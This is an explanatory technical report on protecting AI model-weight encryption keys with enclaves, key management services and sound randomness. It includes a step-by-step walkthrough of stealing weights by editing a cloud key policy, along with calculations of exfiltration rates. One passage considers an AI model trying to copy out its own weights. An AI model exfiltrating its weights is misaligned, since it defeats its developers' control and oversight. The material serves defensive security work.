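# Generating and storing model-weight encryption keys inside trusted execution environments

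## What it means to keep a weight key inside an enclave

A trained AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model performs well. Anyone who has the weights and the model's architecture (the layout of the calculations that use them) can run the model. Developers therefore encrypt the file, but they must then protect the encryption key, which is a much smaller secret. Keeping that key inside an enclave, or trusted execution environment (TEE), means creating and using it only within a part of a computer whose memory the machine's own operating system and administrators cannot read.

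*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the research organisation RAND, focuses on weights because everything spent on training goes into producing one object that a thief can copy. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids that expense and pays only to run the model, which cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words) on the estimate the report used. Keeping the architecture secret adds little protection, because an engineer can memorise it and a thief might infer it from the structure of the weights.

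Strong encryption makes the weight file unusable without the key, so the developer can keep it in ordinary cloud storage. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, describes this arrangement, in which the encrypted file has weaker protection than the machine that decrypts it. A machine has to decrypt the file to run the model, because the processor needs the actual weights to multiply them by the inputs. Methods for computing on encrypted data exist, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged them too immature for models of this size. So at some point one machine holds both the key and the readable weights, and on an ordinary server its administrators can read both.

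### One model on a rented server

Suppose a company has trained a model with 500 billion weights of two bytes each, or one terabyte. It rents a server from a cloud provider, and a hospital will send the model patients' notes to summarise. The host consists of the server's operating system, its hypervisor (the software that divides the server among virtual machines) and the provider's administrators. The server's processor sets aside an enclave. The hardware blocks the host from the enclave's memory and disables debugging tools that could otherwise watch the program run. Intel's SGX and TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP work this way.

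The company does not trust the host, but the host starts the enclave and could load a doctored program that copies the weights out. To make such a change detectable, the hardware computes a hash, or short fingerprint, of the software and settings with which the enclave starts. This hash is called the measurement, and changing one line of the program changes it. The hardware puts the measurement in a statement and signs it with a private key that the host cannot access. The signed statement is called an attestation. The company checks the signature and confirms that the measurement matches that of the program it audited before sending the weights over a channel that ends inside the enclave.

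Inside the enclave, the program generates a random 32-byte data key and uses it to encrypt the terabyte of weights before writing them to the provider's disks. A second key, the wrapping key, encrypts only the data key. The program can then store the wrapped data key next to the encrypted weights. To change the wrapping key, the company re-encrypts 32 bytes instead of a terabyte. But anyone who has the wrapping key can unwrap the data key and read the weights. The company must therefore store the wrapping key securely too, either in this enclave or in a key service elsewhere.

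A dishonest administrator at the cloud provider who reads the enclave's memory from the host gets nothing usable. If the administrator copies the disks, they get a terabyte of encrypted weights and a wrapped copy of the 32-byte key, but they can't unwrap the key to decrypt the weights. If they start an altered copy of the program, its measurement is different, so it fails the company's check and doesn't receive the key.

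### Thirty-two bytes against a terabyte

The key needs its own defence because it is much smaller than the weights. A developer can slow the theft of weights by restricting how much data may leave the machines that hold them. RAND gives the example of a server that lets researchers upload any code and data but limits what comes back to 400 KB an hour. (Its text equates this with about 100 bits per second, which looks like a slip for bytes, since 400 KB an hour is about 111 bytes, or 889 bits, per second.) At 400,000 bytes an hour, one terabyte (10¹² bytes) would take 2.5 million hours to extract.

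| What leaves | Size | Time at 400 KB an hour |
|---|---|---|
| The example model, complete | 1 TB | about 285 years |
| The same model cut to 4 bits per weight | 250 GB | about 71 years |
| A quarter of the 4-bit copy | 62.5 GB | about 18 years |
| A 256-bit data key | 32 bytes | about 0.3 seconds |

The middle rows reflect RAND's warning that a thief may need only part of the weight data. Models perform decently with their weights rounded to 4 bits. Many also have a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only some of the weights on any given input, and RAND thought that a portion such as 25 percent might already carry dangerous capabilities. It advised defenders to set their limits as though the weights were at least ten times smaller, and preferably smaller still.

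The limits are also easy to loosen by accident. RAND suggested that approved researchers might each get an output quota of 1 GB a month, with perhaps fifty accounts at most. An attacker who controlled all fifty could extract the example model in 20 months and its 4-bit copy in five.

*Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) makes the caution more pressing. It modelled thefts in which compromised user accounts smuggle weights out inside ordinary-looking outputs, and found that compressing the model first cut the time needed by multiple orders of magnitude. The result depends on the assumed number of accounts and how much each can hide, but a reduction of two orders of magnitude would bring 285 years down to about three. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) helps the defender. Natural language compresses far better than weights do, so a data centre that compresses its outgoing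 text can work under a much tighter limit. In the strictest arrangement proposed, the most capable model only answers questions from a weaker model, under a limit on bits, and the weaker model writes the text that users see.

None of this protects the key. A random key can't be compressed, but it is only 256 bits long, so 256 yes-or-no answers are enough to leak it. A thief also doesn't have to take the key and the weights together, or by the same route. If the encrypted file sits in ordinary cloud storage, a connection of 10 gigabits per second copies it in under fifteen minutes. The figure of 285 years applies only to weights taken through the guarded exit, which a thief with the key doesn't need to use. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that thieves may copy the encrypted file and wait, hoping that the key leaks or the cipher fails years later.

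The same gap appears in a recent attempt to turn RAND's highest security level into detailed controls. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) puts hardware caps on data leaving the isolated networks where weights reside. (It calls these networks "Weight Enclaves", though they are not TEEs.) It explicitly assumes that the model is much larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary, and says the defender needs other controls where it is not. A key is smaller than almost any answer a model gives, so keys need other controls. The standard specifies a dedicated secure element for them in each AI accelerator, with storage the host cannot access.

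### The requirement and its wording

RAND defines five security levels by the attackers that each should stop. Level 2 should stop professional criminals who make a moderate or untargeted effort. At that level, RAND asks for 256-bit encryption with every key in a key management system, a service that holds keys and controls who may use them. Starting at level 4, RAND asks for the key to be kept inside an enclave.

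A level 4 system can likely thwart most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions. RAND's category includes operations by many of the leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, and operations that the top cyber powers can mount more than a hundred times a year. Level 5 concerns the handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority, and one could only "plausibly" claim that a level 5 system thwarts most of them. Thiergart and colleagues describe an attacker at this level as the equivalent of a thousand people with expertise years ahead of anything public, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion.

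Under RAND's detailed list of level 4 measures, the key that encrypts the weights must originate inside the TEE and be "stored only within the TEE". The enclave must also include protection against physical attacks and run only prespecified, audited and signed code. This code decrypts the weights, runs the model and returns the model's response, but has no way to output the weights or the key.

The conditions depend on one another. Keeping a key inside the enclave does not protect it if the program there has a function that prints it, and auditing the program does little good if someone at the server can read the chip's memory. Protection against physical attacks is the hardest condition to meet with equipment on the market. RAND noted in 2024 that confidential computing (processing data inside a TEE) on graphics processors lacked physical protection, and Thiergart and colleagues reported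 in March 2026 that commercial threat models still excluded physical attacks. A company could therefore follow the line about the key exactly and still fall short of level 4.

The word "only" in RAND's requirement rules out keeping a copy of the key outside the TEE, but paraphrases tend to omit it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic, for example, describe a key "confidentially generated and stored within the TEE". A builder working from that description might put a spare copy in a vault and think the requirement satisfied. Level 5, which includes every level 4 control, explicitly bans any system for retrieving a key that gives access to the weights, so if the key is lost, the data are too. For models in production, level 5 also calls for the weights themselves to stay inside specialised tamper-resistant devices, though RAND knew of no existing device of that kind.

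The line is less clear about wrapped keys. In the example, the data key sits on the provider's disk in encrypted form, which a strict reading would count as storage outside the TEE. The more workable reading is that no usable copy may exist outside the TEE, so a wrapped data key is acceptable and the requirement then applies to the wrapping key. RAND does not specify which reading it intends. Under the more workable one, anyone checking a system has to follow the chain of keys to its end, because generating a data key in an enclave adds very little protection if the key that wraps it sits in an administrator's account.

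The requirement rests on informed judgement, and nobody has shown by experiment that a system which meets it withstands the attackers in question. RAND drew its levels from the literature and from interviews with 32 experts, and it presents them as calibration for security teams rather than as a standard. The experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was a strategic next step, though RAND described it as not yet ready for production in mid-2024 and attached the words "when available" to the level 4 measure. They disagreed deeply about what levels 4 and 5 need overall. Some thought the level 3 measures were sufficient against everyone, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

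### Who distrusts whom

Pattern Labs and Anthropic identify three parties to the use of a model: the model's owner (the company in the example), the provider of the machines (the cloud provider), and the user who supplies the data (the hospital).

The company distrusts the provider, whose staff could copy disks, read memory or substitute another program. It also distrusts users, who might try to reconstruct the weights from the model's answers or send a malformed input that exploits a bug to take over the enclave program. The hospital wants to protect its patients' notes, and it distrusts the company as much as the provider, since a company that builds the enclave program could add a function that saves the notes. The provider wants to assure both customers that it cannot see the weights or the notes. Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that all the parties need to be able to inspect the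 program's source code and check that the running version matches it, for instance by compiling the source themselves and comparing results.

At the upper levels, a company may want to keep a dangerous model's weights out of its own staff's reach from the start of training, so that an attacker can't get them by bribing or impersonating an employee. Thiergart and colleagues also consider a less familiar insider threat, an AI model that tries to copy out its own weights. Their draft has no measures specific to that case, but they expect the defences against states to cover much of it.

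The designer assumes that the attacker controls everything outside the enclave, including the server, the software that launches the enclave, the storage that holds the encrypted weights, and the network. Every message to or from the enclave therefore passes through systems the attacker controls.

Keeping a key inside an enclave still requires trust in the hardware and the audited program. The hardware must isolate memory as its maker claims and measure programs correctly. Its signing key must stay secret, because a thief who obtains it can forge an attestation for a program running outside any enclave. The audited program must be free of exploitable bugs. Even then, the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body whose threat model Pattern Labs and Anthropic adopt, aims only to make an attack on a running enclave no longer "economically or logically viable". That target is sensible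 against a dishonest administrator but harder to interpret against an attacker with $1 billion to spend.

### What the requirement leaves open

The model has to answer questions, and its answers reveal information about it. In model extraction, an attacker uses many queries to work out some or all of the weights. In distillation, the attacker trains a second model to imitate the first one's answers. Neither attack involves the key. The enclave decrypts the weights, runs the model and returns the response, as the audited code should, and the attacker collects the responses. RAND's experts agreed mainly that the feasibility of these attacks is very uncertain. Query limits and monitoring for unusual patterns address both attacks, and a developer needs these defenses wherever the key is kept. The same goes for ordinary misuse, in which a customer asks the model for help with something harmful.

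Readable copies of the weights outside the enclave are a more ordinary gap and probably a wider one. The company in the example trained its model before any enclave was involved, so when it sends the weights in, the original stays on the training machines. Researchers may hold further copies, since popular tools for debugging models and studying their inner workings need full access to the weights. Backups add still more copies. RAND says that a less secure copy is an independent path to the weights, however good the rest of the system is, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic say the same of insecure backups. The remedies they describe are to destroy the readable copy once the encrypted one exists, or to train inside a TEE from the start.

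The requirement does not cover denial of service. The host supplies the enclave's power and carries its traffic, and it can cut off either. RAND leaves availability out of its scope, and at level 5 it tells developers to put the security of the weights well above keeping the system running. An interruption usually means some hours of lost service, but if a key exists only inside the enclave, the host can destroy the key by destroying the enclave. If the company has followed the advice about stray copies and erased every other readable version of its model, and the key cannot survive a restart, an administrator who switches off the server leaves the company with no readable copy.

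## Choosing where the key is created and who can use it

The company could avoid losing its model this way by keeping the wrapping key in a service outside the enclave, usually a key management service (KMS). But then the people who run that service may be able to decrypt the weights. A good KMS never releases its own keys. A caller sends it a wrapped data key, and the KMS unwraps and returns the data key if its access policy allows. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that a person therefore needs permission under the policy, rather than knowledge of the wrapping key, to decrypt the weights.

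### Three places for the key service

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe three places where the KMS can run. The most convenient is the cloud provider's own KMS, which the company uses through its account with the provider. Some cloud services can already check an enclave's attestation, so the company mainly has to write a policy that specifies the measurement of its audited program. The wrapping key originates in the provider's data centre. The enclave can have data keys unwrapped there, but so can any other caller the policy allows and anyone who can change the policy. The provider can too, because its staff have physical and network access to the machines that run the service and could bypass the policy.

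Providers can restrict their own staff's access. Amazon Web Services (AWS) designed its Nitro server platform to give AWS operators no access, put that guarantee in its service terms, and had the outside firm NCC Group review the claim. This is useful evidence about the servers, but a customer would need similar evidence about the KMS.

Alternatively, the company can create the key in its own KMS on a machine it controls, either in its own building or with a different cloud provider. The provider that hosts the model then loses its access to the key, but the company's KMS administrators still have access. This option takes much more work because the company has to protect the keys on the machine, secure a connection across the internet and write code that checks attestations. A mistake in that code could let an altered enclave pass as the audited one. The host also carries the connection,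 so it can impersonate the KMS if the program in the enclave doesn't properly check the KMS's certificate.

The remaining option is to run the KMS as an extra service inside the enclave that runs the model. The key is created there and never leaves. If the service has no administrative interface, only the audited program can cause a decryption. This removes the outside connection, but the company still has to build a secure KMS, and the enclave makes that harder. Some virtual-machine enclaves have no permanent storage and no repeatable way to produce the same secret after a restart. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest an enclave that stays on and keeps the key in its encrypted memory, though they concede that this adds complications. Because the key exists only in the enclave, the company can't use it to encrypt the model in its own offices, so it must first send the readable weights into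 the enclave or train the model there.

### How a policy edit decrypts the model

Pattern Labs and Anthropic give an example of an attack on the cloud provider's KMS. Suppose the company keeps its encrypted terabyte in S3, the AWS storage service, and its wrapping key in AWS KMS. The policy lets only the audited enclave unwrap data keys. An attacker then takes over the company's AWS administrator account, perhaps by phishing. With the two keys of the earlier example, the attack would go like this:

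1. The attacker looks through the company's storage and finds the encrypted weights and the wrapped data key.
2. The attacker finds out which key in AWS KMS wrapped the data key.
3. The policy doesn't let the administrator account decrypt anything, but the account can edit the policy. The attacker adds a line that gives the account permission.
4. The attacker sends the wrapped data key to AWS KMS, which checks the edited policy, unwraps the data key and returns it.
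5. The attacker downloads the terabyte and decrypts it on another machine.

Nobody read the wrapping key, which never left AWS KMS. The enclave kept running the audited program, its memory stayed private, and its attestations were genuine. The attacker didn't need access to the server.

Preventing anyone from reading a key and preventing anyone else from using it are separate problems, and a builder has to solve both. Good hardware can keep the key from being read, but who can use it depends on every account that can request a decryption, edit the policy or give another account the right to edit it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that whoever can edit the policy can technically decrypt the model. An attacker needs only one such account, and might get it through a hacked workstation, a leaked access token or a recruited employee. Anyone evaluating a system therefore needs the full list of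 these accounts as well as the hardware's certificates.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic write that running the KMS on the owner's host eliminates the risk that an attacker will edit the policy. That is true of the attacker in this example, whose AWS account gives no control over that host. But the company's own KMS also has administrators, and an attacker can phish them too. Running its own KMS moves the risk to a group of people the company chooses and can keep small.

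A KMS inside the enclave can remove the editable policy. If its rules are part of the measured program, changing a rule changes the measurement, and the altered program doesn't get the key. However, the company will eventually need to update the program and pass the key to the new version. Whoever approves new versions has much the same power that the policy editor had. Abusing that power is harder, because the attacker has to get malicious code past its auditors.

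### Generated inside or released into

Pattern Labs and Anthropic read the level 4 condition in RAND's report, that the key be generated and stored only within the TEE, as "effectively requiring" a KMS inside the enclave. NVIDIA takes a different approach in its reference architecture *Deploying Proprietary Models Securely with NVIDIA Confidential Computing on Self-Hosted Virtual Machines* (last updated in June 2026). The architecture is for developers who want to install their models on customers' machines without showing customers the weights.

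In NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, the model's developer encrypts the weights and loads the keys into an on-premises KMS, along with a policy for releasing them. The customer's operator starts the enclave, a verifier checks its attestation, and the KMS releases the keys into the enclave. Usable copies therefore exist outside the TEE, both where the developer encrypted the weights and in the KMS, so this procedure doesn't meet RAND's condition even on the looser reading.

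RAND's wording favours the strict view. Level 4 uses the word "only", and the level 5 proposal for specialised devices says that the weights themselves "(and not just their decryption keys)" must stay inside the TEE. That phrase makes most sense if level 4 already confined the keys there. Pattern Labs also has some standing to interpret the text, since Dan Lahav, one of RAND's six authors, worked there.

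A good security argument also supports the strict view. Level 4 concerns attackers who can recruit or impersonate a company's employees. If the key is generated in the enclave and never leaves it, no employee can release it. Attackers also can't steal it from a second machine or intercept its delivery.

Even so, the reference design in Pattern Labs and Anthropic's own paper uses an external KMS to send the data key to the enclave. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025), a post accompanying the paper, likewise describes a key server that releases keys to machines that prove their software is genuine. Anthropic called the work early research and did not commit to a final form. Still, the design shows that accepting the strict reading of RAND doesn't make the in-enclave KMS easy to adopt.

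The best argument for releasing a key into the enclave is recovery. If the server is destroyed, the KMS still has the key, and a replacement server can run the model again the same day. RAND deliberately gives up this benefit at level 5 by banning key retrieval. An outside KMS can also supply a hundred servers, whereas an enclave that generated its own key would have to pass it to the other ninety-nine, which is also a kind of release. The developer can cut off a customer by refusing further releases, although an enclave that is already running keeps the key it has.

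The engineering is easier as well, because a company can buy much of it. NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* describes a working version built with products from the security company Fortanix. One product checks attestations, and another stores or wraps the model keys and releases them under the policy. Fortanix (2025) advertised "HSM-gated key release" when it announced its joint platform with NVIDIA. An HSM, or hardware security module, is a tamper-resistant device that holds keys and performs a small set of operations with them. Laboratories test HSMs against FIPS 140-3, a US government standard, while a KMS that a company writes for its own enclave starts without any such testing.

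RAND cites the use of HSMs to protect the private keys of root certificate authorities, the organisations that ultimately vouch for the identity of websites, as a precedent for the level 5 devices that would hold whole models. It considered those level 5 devices far more robust than its other approaches because people could reach the weights only through a few predetermined operations. (RAND specifies "Security Level 6" of FIPS 140-3 for the enclosure, but the standard has only four levels.) But certification of an HSM covers the device and not the company's choice of who may use the key. In the AWS example, a perfect HSM would still have carried out the attacker's request.

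Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of adversary. NVIDIA identifies theft by the infrastructure's owner as the biggest risk to a model's developer, and releasing the key only to an attested enclave is a sensible defence against that. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* covers host administrators and anyone else with privileged access to the infrastructure, but excludes a compromised key-release administrator and physical attacks. A system at RAND's level 4 has to deal with both. A developer could reasonably use NVIDIA's design to put a model in a bank's data centre, but shouldn't describe the result as level 4.

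The location of the KMS raises a further problem, because NVIDIA's design allows it to sit on the premises of the customer, whom the developer doesn't trust with the weights. The developer controls the key policy, but the customer controls the infrastructure. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that anyone other than the model's owner who controls a KMS protected only by software policies can technically decrypt the weights. So the developer needs an HSM or an enclave beneath the KMS to stop the customer's administrators from bypassing the policy. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template*, which covers a related design, leaves some choices to the operator, including the external KMS. Systems built from these blueprints may therefore differ in their protection, and an evaluator should ask whose machine holds the keys and what isolates them.

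A compromise would be to run the KMS in its own enclave. It could generate the wrapping key there, supply it to many model servers and build its release rules into the measured program. It is unclear whether this would meet RAND's requirement, which refers to "the TEE" and doesn't cover a key that passes from one enclave to another. This design would at least remove any administrator's ability to edit the policy alone, which is the weakness exploited in the AWS example.

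### Controlling the administrators

If a policy remains editable, people will edit it often. NVIDIA's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control* calls for recording the new measurement and approving a policy change after an update to an enclave's software. A malicious edit can go unnoticed among these routine ones.

RAND recommends that, from level 3, at least two people approve any update to sensitive code, with no way around the rule, such as a "force submit" button or direct access to the files. The same rule suits key policies, since changing one line in a policy can expose the weights, just as a code change can. The KMS has to enforce the rule, because a requirement in the staff handbook would not have stopped the edit in the AWS example, where the service accepted a change from a single administrator. The company also has to protect the approval rule itself, or an attacker can switch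 it off before editing the policy.

Two approvals don't help much if the attacker controls two employees' laptops. At level 4, RAND therefore adds a delay of at least 24 hours between proposing and approving a change to the code that gives access to the weights. This stops an attacker from proposing and approving a change while the employees are asleep. For a key policy, the delay should probably apply only to edits that widen access, because a company that discovers a flaw in an enclave program needs to remove that program's access immediately.

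Anthropic has also considered key servers run by independent parties, who would check the trusted code themselves. If the company wrapped the data key twice, under keys held by two organisations, both would have to agree before an enclave could decrypt the weights. An attacker who had taken over the company's administrator account would still need the other organisation's agreement. But either organisation could block a restart, by accident or on purpose.

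#### Keeping the KMS offline

An enclave needs the KMS only when it loads the weights. The decrypted weights then stay in its memory, so it can answer questions for weeks without contacting the KMS again. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that developers of particularly risky models keep the KMS offline by default and connect it, manually or automatically, only for loading. If a developer loads its model once a week and the KMS is online for ten minutes each time, an attacker can reach it for about 0.1 percent of the week.

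A patient attacker with an administrator's credentials can wait for the ten minutes when the KMS is connected, so the company still needs to control policy edits. Keeping the KMS offline protects better against someone who wants to use newly obtained credentials immediately, but it also slows down replacing a failed server or adding capacity. If a machine connects the KMS automatically, that machine becomes the attacker's next target.

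The practice suits a KMS that the company runs itself, because the company can unplug it, which it can't do with the cloud provider's KMS. The nearest equivalent there is disabling the key, but an administrator with the right to re-enable it can undo that in seconds. An in-enclave KMS that keeps its key in memory has to run constantly.

#### Logging every use

Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend logging each use of the KMS to decrypt the weights, wherever it runs. Since loading is rare, the company can match every key release against a planned enclave start, and even one unexplained release is reason to investigate. NVIDIA's *Appendix C. Component Responsibilities and Interfaces* also includes the policy version in the logs, so an investigator can see which rules were in force when the KMS released the key.

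In the AWS example, the log would record the decryption at about the moment the attacker received the data key, too late to prevent the theft. The policy edit comes earlier, so an alarm on policy edits is more valuable, especially if edits take a day to come into force. The attacker may also try to erase the logs. At RAND's level 4, logs go through one-way hardware to a separate, isolated network, so nobody can alter them from the original system.

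### The placements against four adversaries

The table below applies these points to the company's rented server. It assumes the attacker already has a copy of the encrypted weights and the enclave's program has no exploitable bugs. The host administrator controls the server but has no rights over the KMS. The cloud provider row assumes an independent chip maker's hardware signs the attestations. If the provider's own platform signs them, as with AWS Nitro, the company must trust the provider under all three placements. In the last row, the thief attacks the server while it is running the model.

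| Adversary | Cloud provider's KMS | KMS run by the model's owner | KMS inside the enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host administrator | Can't get the key while the policy admits only the audited enclave | Can't get the key on the same condition, but can attack the connection to the KMS | Can't read the key, but may destroy it by switching off the server |
| Cloud provider | Can decrypt, because it runs the KMS | Can't decrypt if the KMS is outside its control | Can't decrypt, but may destroy the key |
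| Owner's own insider | Can decrypt if one person can edit the policy | Can decrypt if one person can edit the policy or take over the KMS | Has to get a malicious program approved and the key passed to it |
| Thief with physical access | May take the data key from the server, or forge an attestation and request it | Same, and can also attack the KMS machine if no HSM protects it | May take both the data key and the wrapping key from one machine |

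## Generating the key and encrypting the weights

An enclave that creates its own data key needs 32 bytes that nobody else can predict. If the host can guess them, it can decrypt the weights on its own disks without reading the enclave's memory. Good random numbers are hard to get in an enclave because much of what a computer treats as random comes through devices that the host controls.

### Sources of randomness

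Linux collects unpredictability, or entropy, from several sources and mixes it into a pool, which seeds the random number generator that programs use. The main source is the timing of interrupts, the signals that devices send when, for instance, a network packet arrives. In a virtual-machine enclave, the host delivers those interrupts, so it can record or choose their timing. The host can also offer the enclave a virtual random-number device and keep a copy of every number the device supplies.

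Two instructions in Intel and AMD processors avoid this problem. RDRAND returns a number from a generator inside the chip. RDSEED returns output closer to the chip's physical noise source and is meant for seeding other generators. In January 2024, the Intel engineer Kirill Shutemov, in *[RFC] Randomness on confidential computing platforms*, argued that, without special trusted hardware, these instructions are the only entropy source that nothing outside the enclave can observe.

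The host's sources can still go into the pool. In *x86/coco*, the security developer Jason Donenfeld (2024) points out that extra input, even garbage, can improve Linux's generator but can't make it worse. The host would need to know every input to predict the output. So an enclave program should take its key from the kernel's mixed generator, through the getrandom call, and never from a host-supplied device alone.

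Amazon's Nitro enclaves have another source of randomness, a security module with its own hardware random-number generator. A Linux patch by Amazon's Alexander Graf (2023) lets the enclave's kernel read from it on demand. *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2024), a guide by the security firm Trail of Bits, describes the kernel mixing this output with that of the processor's RDRAND and RDSEED instructions. The module protects against whoever administers the rented server, but it is part of AWS's platform, so a company that distrusts AWS still depends on the processor's instructions.

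An enclave can also fetch random bytes from AWS KMS. Trail of Bits' *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2026) lists GenerateRandom among the requests that KMS can tie to an enclave's attestation, and suggests using it to add entropy. These bytes can supplement good local randomness but are a poor substitute for it, because the enclave needs a secret of its own to receive them privately. If the host can predict the enclave's random numbers from the start, it can work out the keys that protect the connection and read the bytes as they arrive.

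### When the hardware source fails

RDRAND and RDSEED set a flag showing whether they succeeded, which software has to check. Shutemov worried that a host could exhaust both instructions by calling them from many processor cores at once. Linux would then fall back on sources the host controls, and programs in the enclave would keep receiving numbers that looked random. He proposed making the enclave retry forever, so that such an attack would interrupt the service rather than put the enclave's secrets at risk.

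His colleague Dave Hansen called this a "theoretical attack with theoretical buggy software" and preferred to log a warning. Elena Reshetova, also of Intel, replied that a warning wouldn't help, because few people would look in the log and a well-behaved program that asks the kernel for a random number can't detect that the number is weak.

Information from Intel and AMD changed the argument. Donenfeld, in *[PATCH v2 0/2] CoCo/RDRAND brokenness fixes*, wrote that a failure of RDRAND implies a broken processor. If so, heavy load should not be enough to cause a failure. A broken processor would still be catastrophic in an enclave, so Donenfeld's final change makes a confidential Linux guest collect 256 bits from RDRAND at startup and halt if it can't. Phoronix's *CoCo VMs On Linux Will Now Panic If RdRand Is Broken* reported that the change went into the kernel ahead of the third test release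 of Linux 6.9, in April 2024. Anyone checking an older kernel can look for the fix under CVE-2024-35875, the vulnerability number that Szubowicz, in *x86/coco*, gave when proposing it for CentOS Stream 9.

The check covers only the initial seed and catches only failures that the processor reports. In October 2025, Gregory Price (2025), in *[PATCH v2] x86/amd*, described a different kind of failure, in which RDSEED on AMD's Zen 5 chips could return zero while signalling success. This happened in more than 10 percent of apparently successful reads. He reproduced the fault reliably by running two threads per core. One thread on each core called RDSEED constantly, while the other threads together worked through about 90 percent of the memory.

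AMD (2025) confirmed the flaw, rated its severity as high and warned that a local attacker could influence the values RDSEED returns. The flaw affects the 16-bit and 32-bit forms of the instruction but not the 64-bit form. Snowhill (2025), in *[PATCH v2] x86/amd*, quotes an exchange in which the Linux maintainer Borislav Petkov said that, as far as he knew, RDRAND was unaffected, and Donenfeld concluded that the flaw had no impact on the random number generator in 64-bit Linux kernels.

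The danger was therefore to programs that called RDSEED directly. If such a program built its 32-byte data key from eight 32-bit reads, and each read independently had a 10 percent chance of returning a false zero, about 57 percent of its keys would contain at least one block of zeros. Most of those keys would still have far too many unknown bits to guess, but an attacker who could raise the rate of false zeros would eventually get a key with few enough unknown bits to find by brute force.

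AMD dated the microcode fix for its EPYC 9005 server chips to 28 October 2025, and a fix by Price makes Linux check the microcode revision. Before patching, software could use the 64-bit form of RDSEED, hide the instruction, or treat every zero it returns as a failure and try again. AMD also offers a setting to hide RDSEED when a virtual machine is launched, but in an enclave the host controls the launch, so the company encrypting the weights should put the workaround in the measured program.

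#### Cloned and restored machines

Random numbers can also repeat when the hardware works correctly. A generator is deterministic between additions of fresh entropy, so two virtual machines restored from the same memory snapshot produce the same random bytes until their entropy pools receive different input. Two copies of the enclave could then create the same data key. If the host could also make the copies follow different code paths, one might publish as an identifier the same bytes that the other used as a key.

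Some hypervisors notify a guest after cloning or restoring it so that it can reseed its random number generator, but a hostile host can withhold the notice. AMD designed SEV-SNP to stop a host from replaying old memory, which makes the attack harder than on an ordinary virtual machine, but other platforms may not have the same protection. A simple precaution is to mix in new RDRAND output immediately before generating a key, because each copy of the guest runs the instruction separately and gets a different number.

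### Building the keys

With a sound generator, the company's enclave can create a 256-bit data key and protect it with the wrapping key. A large model usually comes as many files, and using the data key directly on all of them would make it hard to keep track of what the key had encrypted. The enclave can instead derive a separate key for each file with HKDF, a standard key-derivation function:

file key = HKDF(data key, salt, "model A, version 7, file 12")

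HKDF first hashes the data key together with the salt, a random value that doesn't have to be secret. It then hashes the result with the label. The same inputs always give the same file key, so the enclave can recompute file keys as needed and only has to preserve the data key. Changing the label or the salt gives a key that looks unrelated. An attacker who obtained the key to file 12 could decrypt that file, but couldn't use the key to derive the data key or the key to file 13.

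The complete procedure is then:

1. The enclave draws 32 random bytes for the data key and another 32 for the salt.
2. It derives a file key with HKDF.
3. It divides the file into chunks and encrypts each one under the file key.
4. It has the data key wrapped, either by its own KMS or by an outside one.
5. It writes the encrypted chunks, the salt and the wrapped data key to the host's disks.

AWS KMS complicates the fourth step because, as Trail of Bits notes, its attested requests don't include Encrypt. An enclave can still call Encrypt, but without the attestation checks, so Trail of Bits concludes that enclaves should encrypt with data keys instead of directly with the KMS key.

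A program that reuses a wrapped key it finds on the disk could end up using an attacker's key. An attacker with permission to call Encrypt could wrap a data key they chose and leave it where the program looks. If the enclave unwrapped that key and used it to encrypt the next version of the model, the attacker could decrypt the new weights. Using a fresh data key for every new encryption prevents this.

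### Encrypting one terabyte

The usual cipher for the third step is AES-GCM, which provides authenticated encryption, meaning that it hides the data and detects changes to it. It takes a key, the data and a nonce, which is a 96-bit number that must be different each time the key is used. It can also take associated data, which it authenticates without encrypting. The output is the encrypted data and a tag, normally 128 bits long. Decryption fails if anyone has changed the encrypted data, the nonce, the associated data or the tag.

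AES-GCM encrypts data by turning the key and nonce into a long stream of random-looking bits and combining it with the data by exclusive-or (XOR), which flips a data bit wherever the stream has a 1. It numbers each 16-byte block with a 32-bit counter, so one message can't exceed about 64 GiB, and the example terabyte would need at least 15 messages. Smaller chunks are more practical because the enclave should check a chunk's tag before using its data. With 4 MiB chunks, it can check and load the model a little at a time.

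#### Why a nonce must not repeat

If two chunks share a key and a nonce, they are encrypted with the same stream. An attacker who XORs the two encrypted chunks cancels out the stream and gets the XOR of the weights. If the attacker knows one of the chunks, perhaps because it comes from a published model the company built on, they can read the other immediately. Otherwise, they still learn a good deal, because the bits that encode a weight's sign and size follow predictable patterns.

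Repeating a nonce also breaks authentication. The tag depends on a secret authentication subkey through a polynomial whose coefficients come from the encrypted data. Two tags made with the same nonce give the attacker an equation in which the subkey is the only unknown. For a pair of 4 MiB chunks, the equation has at most about 262,000 solutions, few enough to try, and the right one lets the attacker forge tags. The *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2025) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which publishes the GCM standard, lists this among the mode's significant limitations.

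#### Random nonces against counters

One terabyte (10¹² bytes) divides into 238,419 chunks of 4 MiB, the last one partly full. The simplest method gives each chunk a random nonce. The chance that any two of n random nonces match is roughly n² divided by twice the number of possible nonces, which is n²/2⁹⁷ for 96-bit nonces.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Chunks in 1 TB | 238,419 |
| Space for all the tags | 3.8 MB |
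| NIST's limit for one key with random nonces | 2³², or about 4.3 billion encryptions |
| Share of the limit used by one pass over the model | 0.0056% |
| Chance of a repeated nonce in one pass | about 3.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
| Chance of a repeated nonce at NIST's limit | about 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

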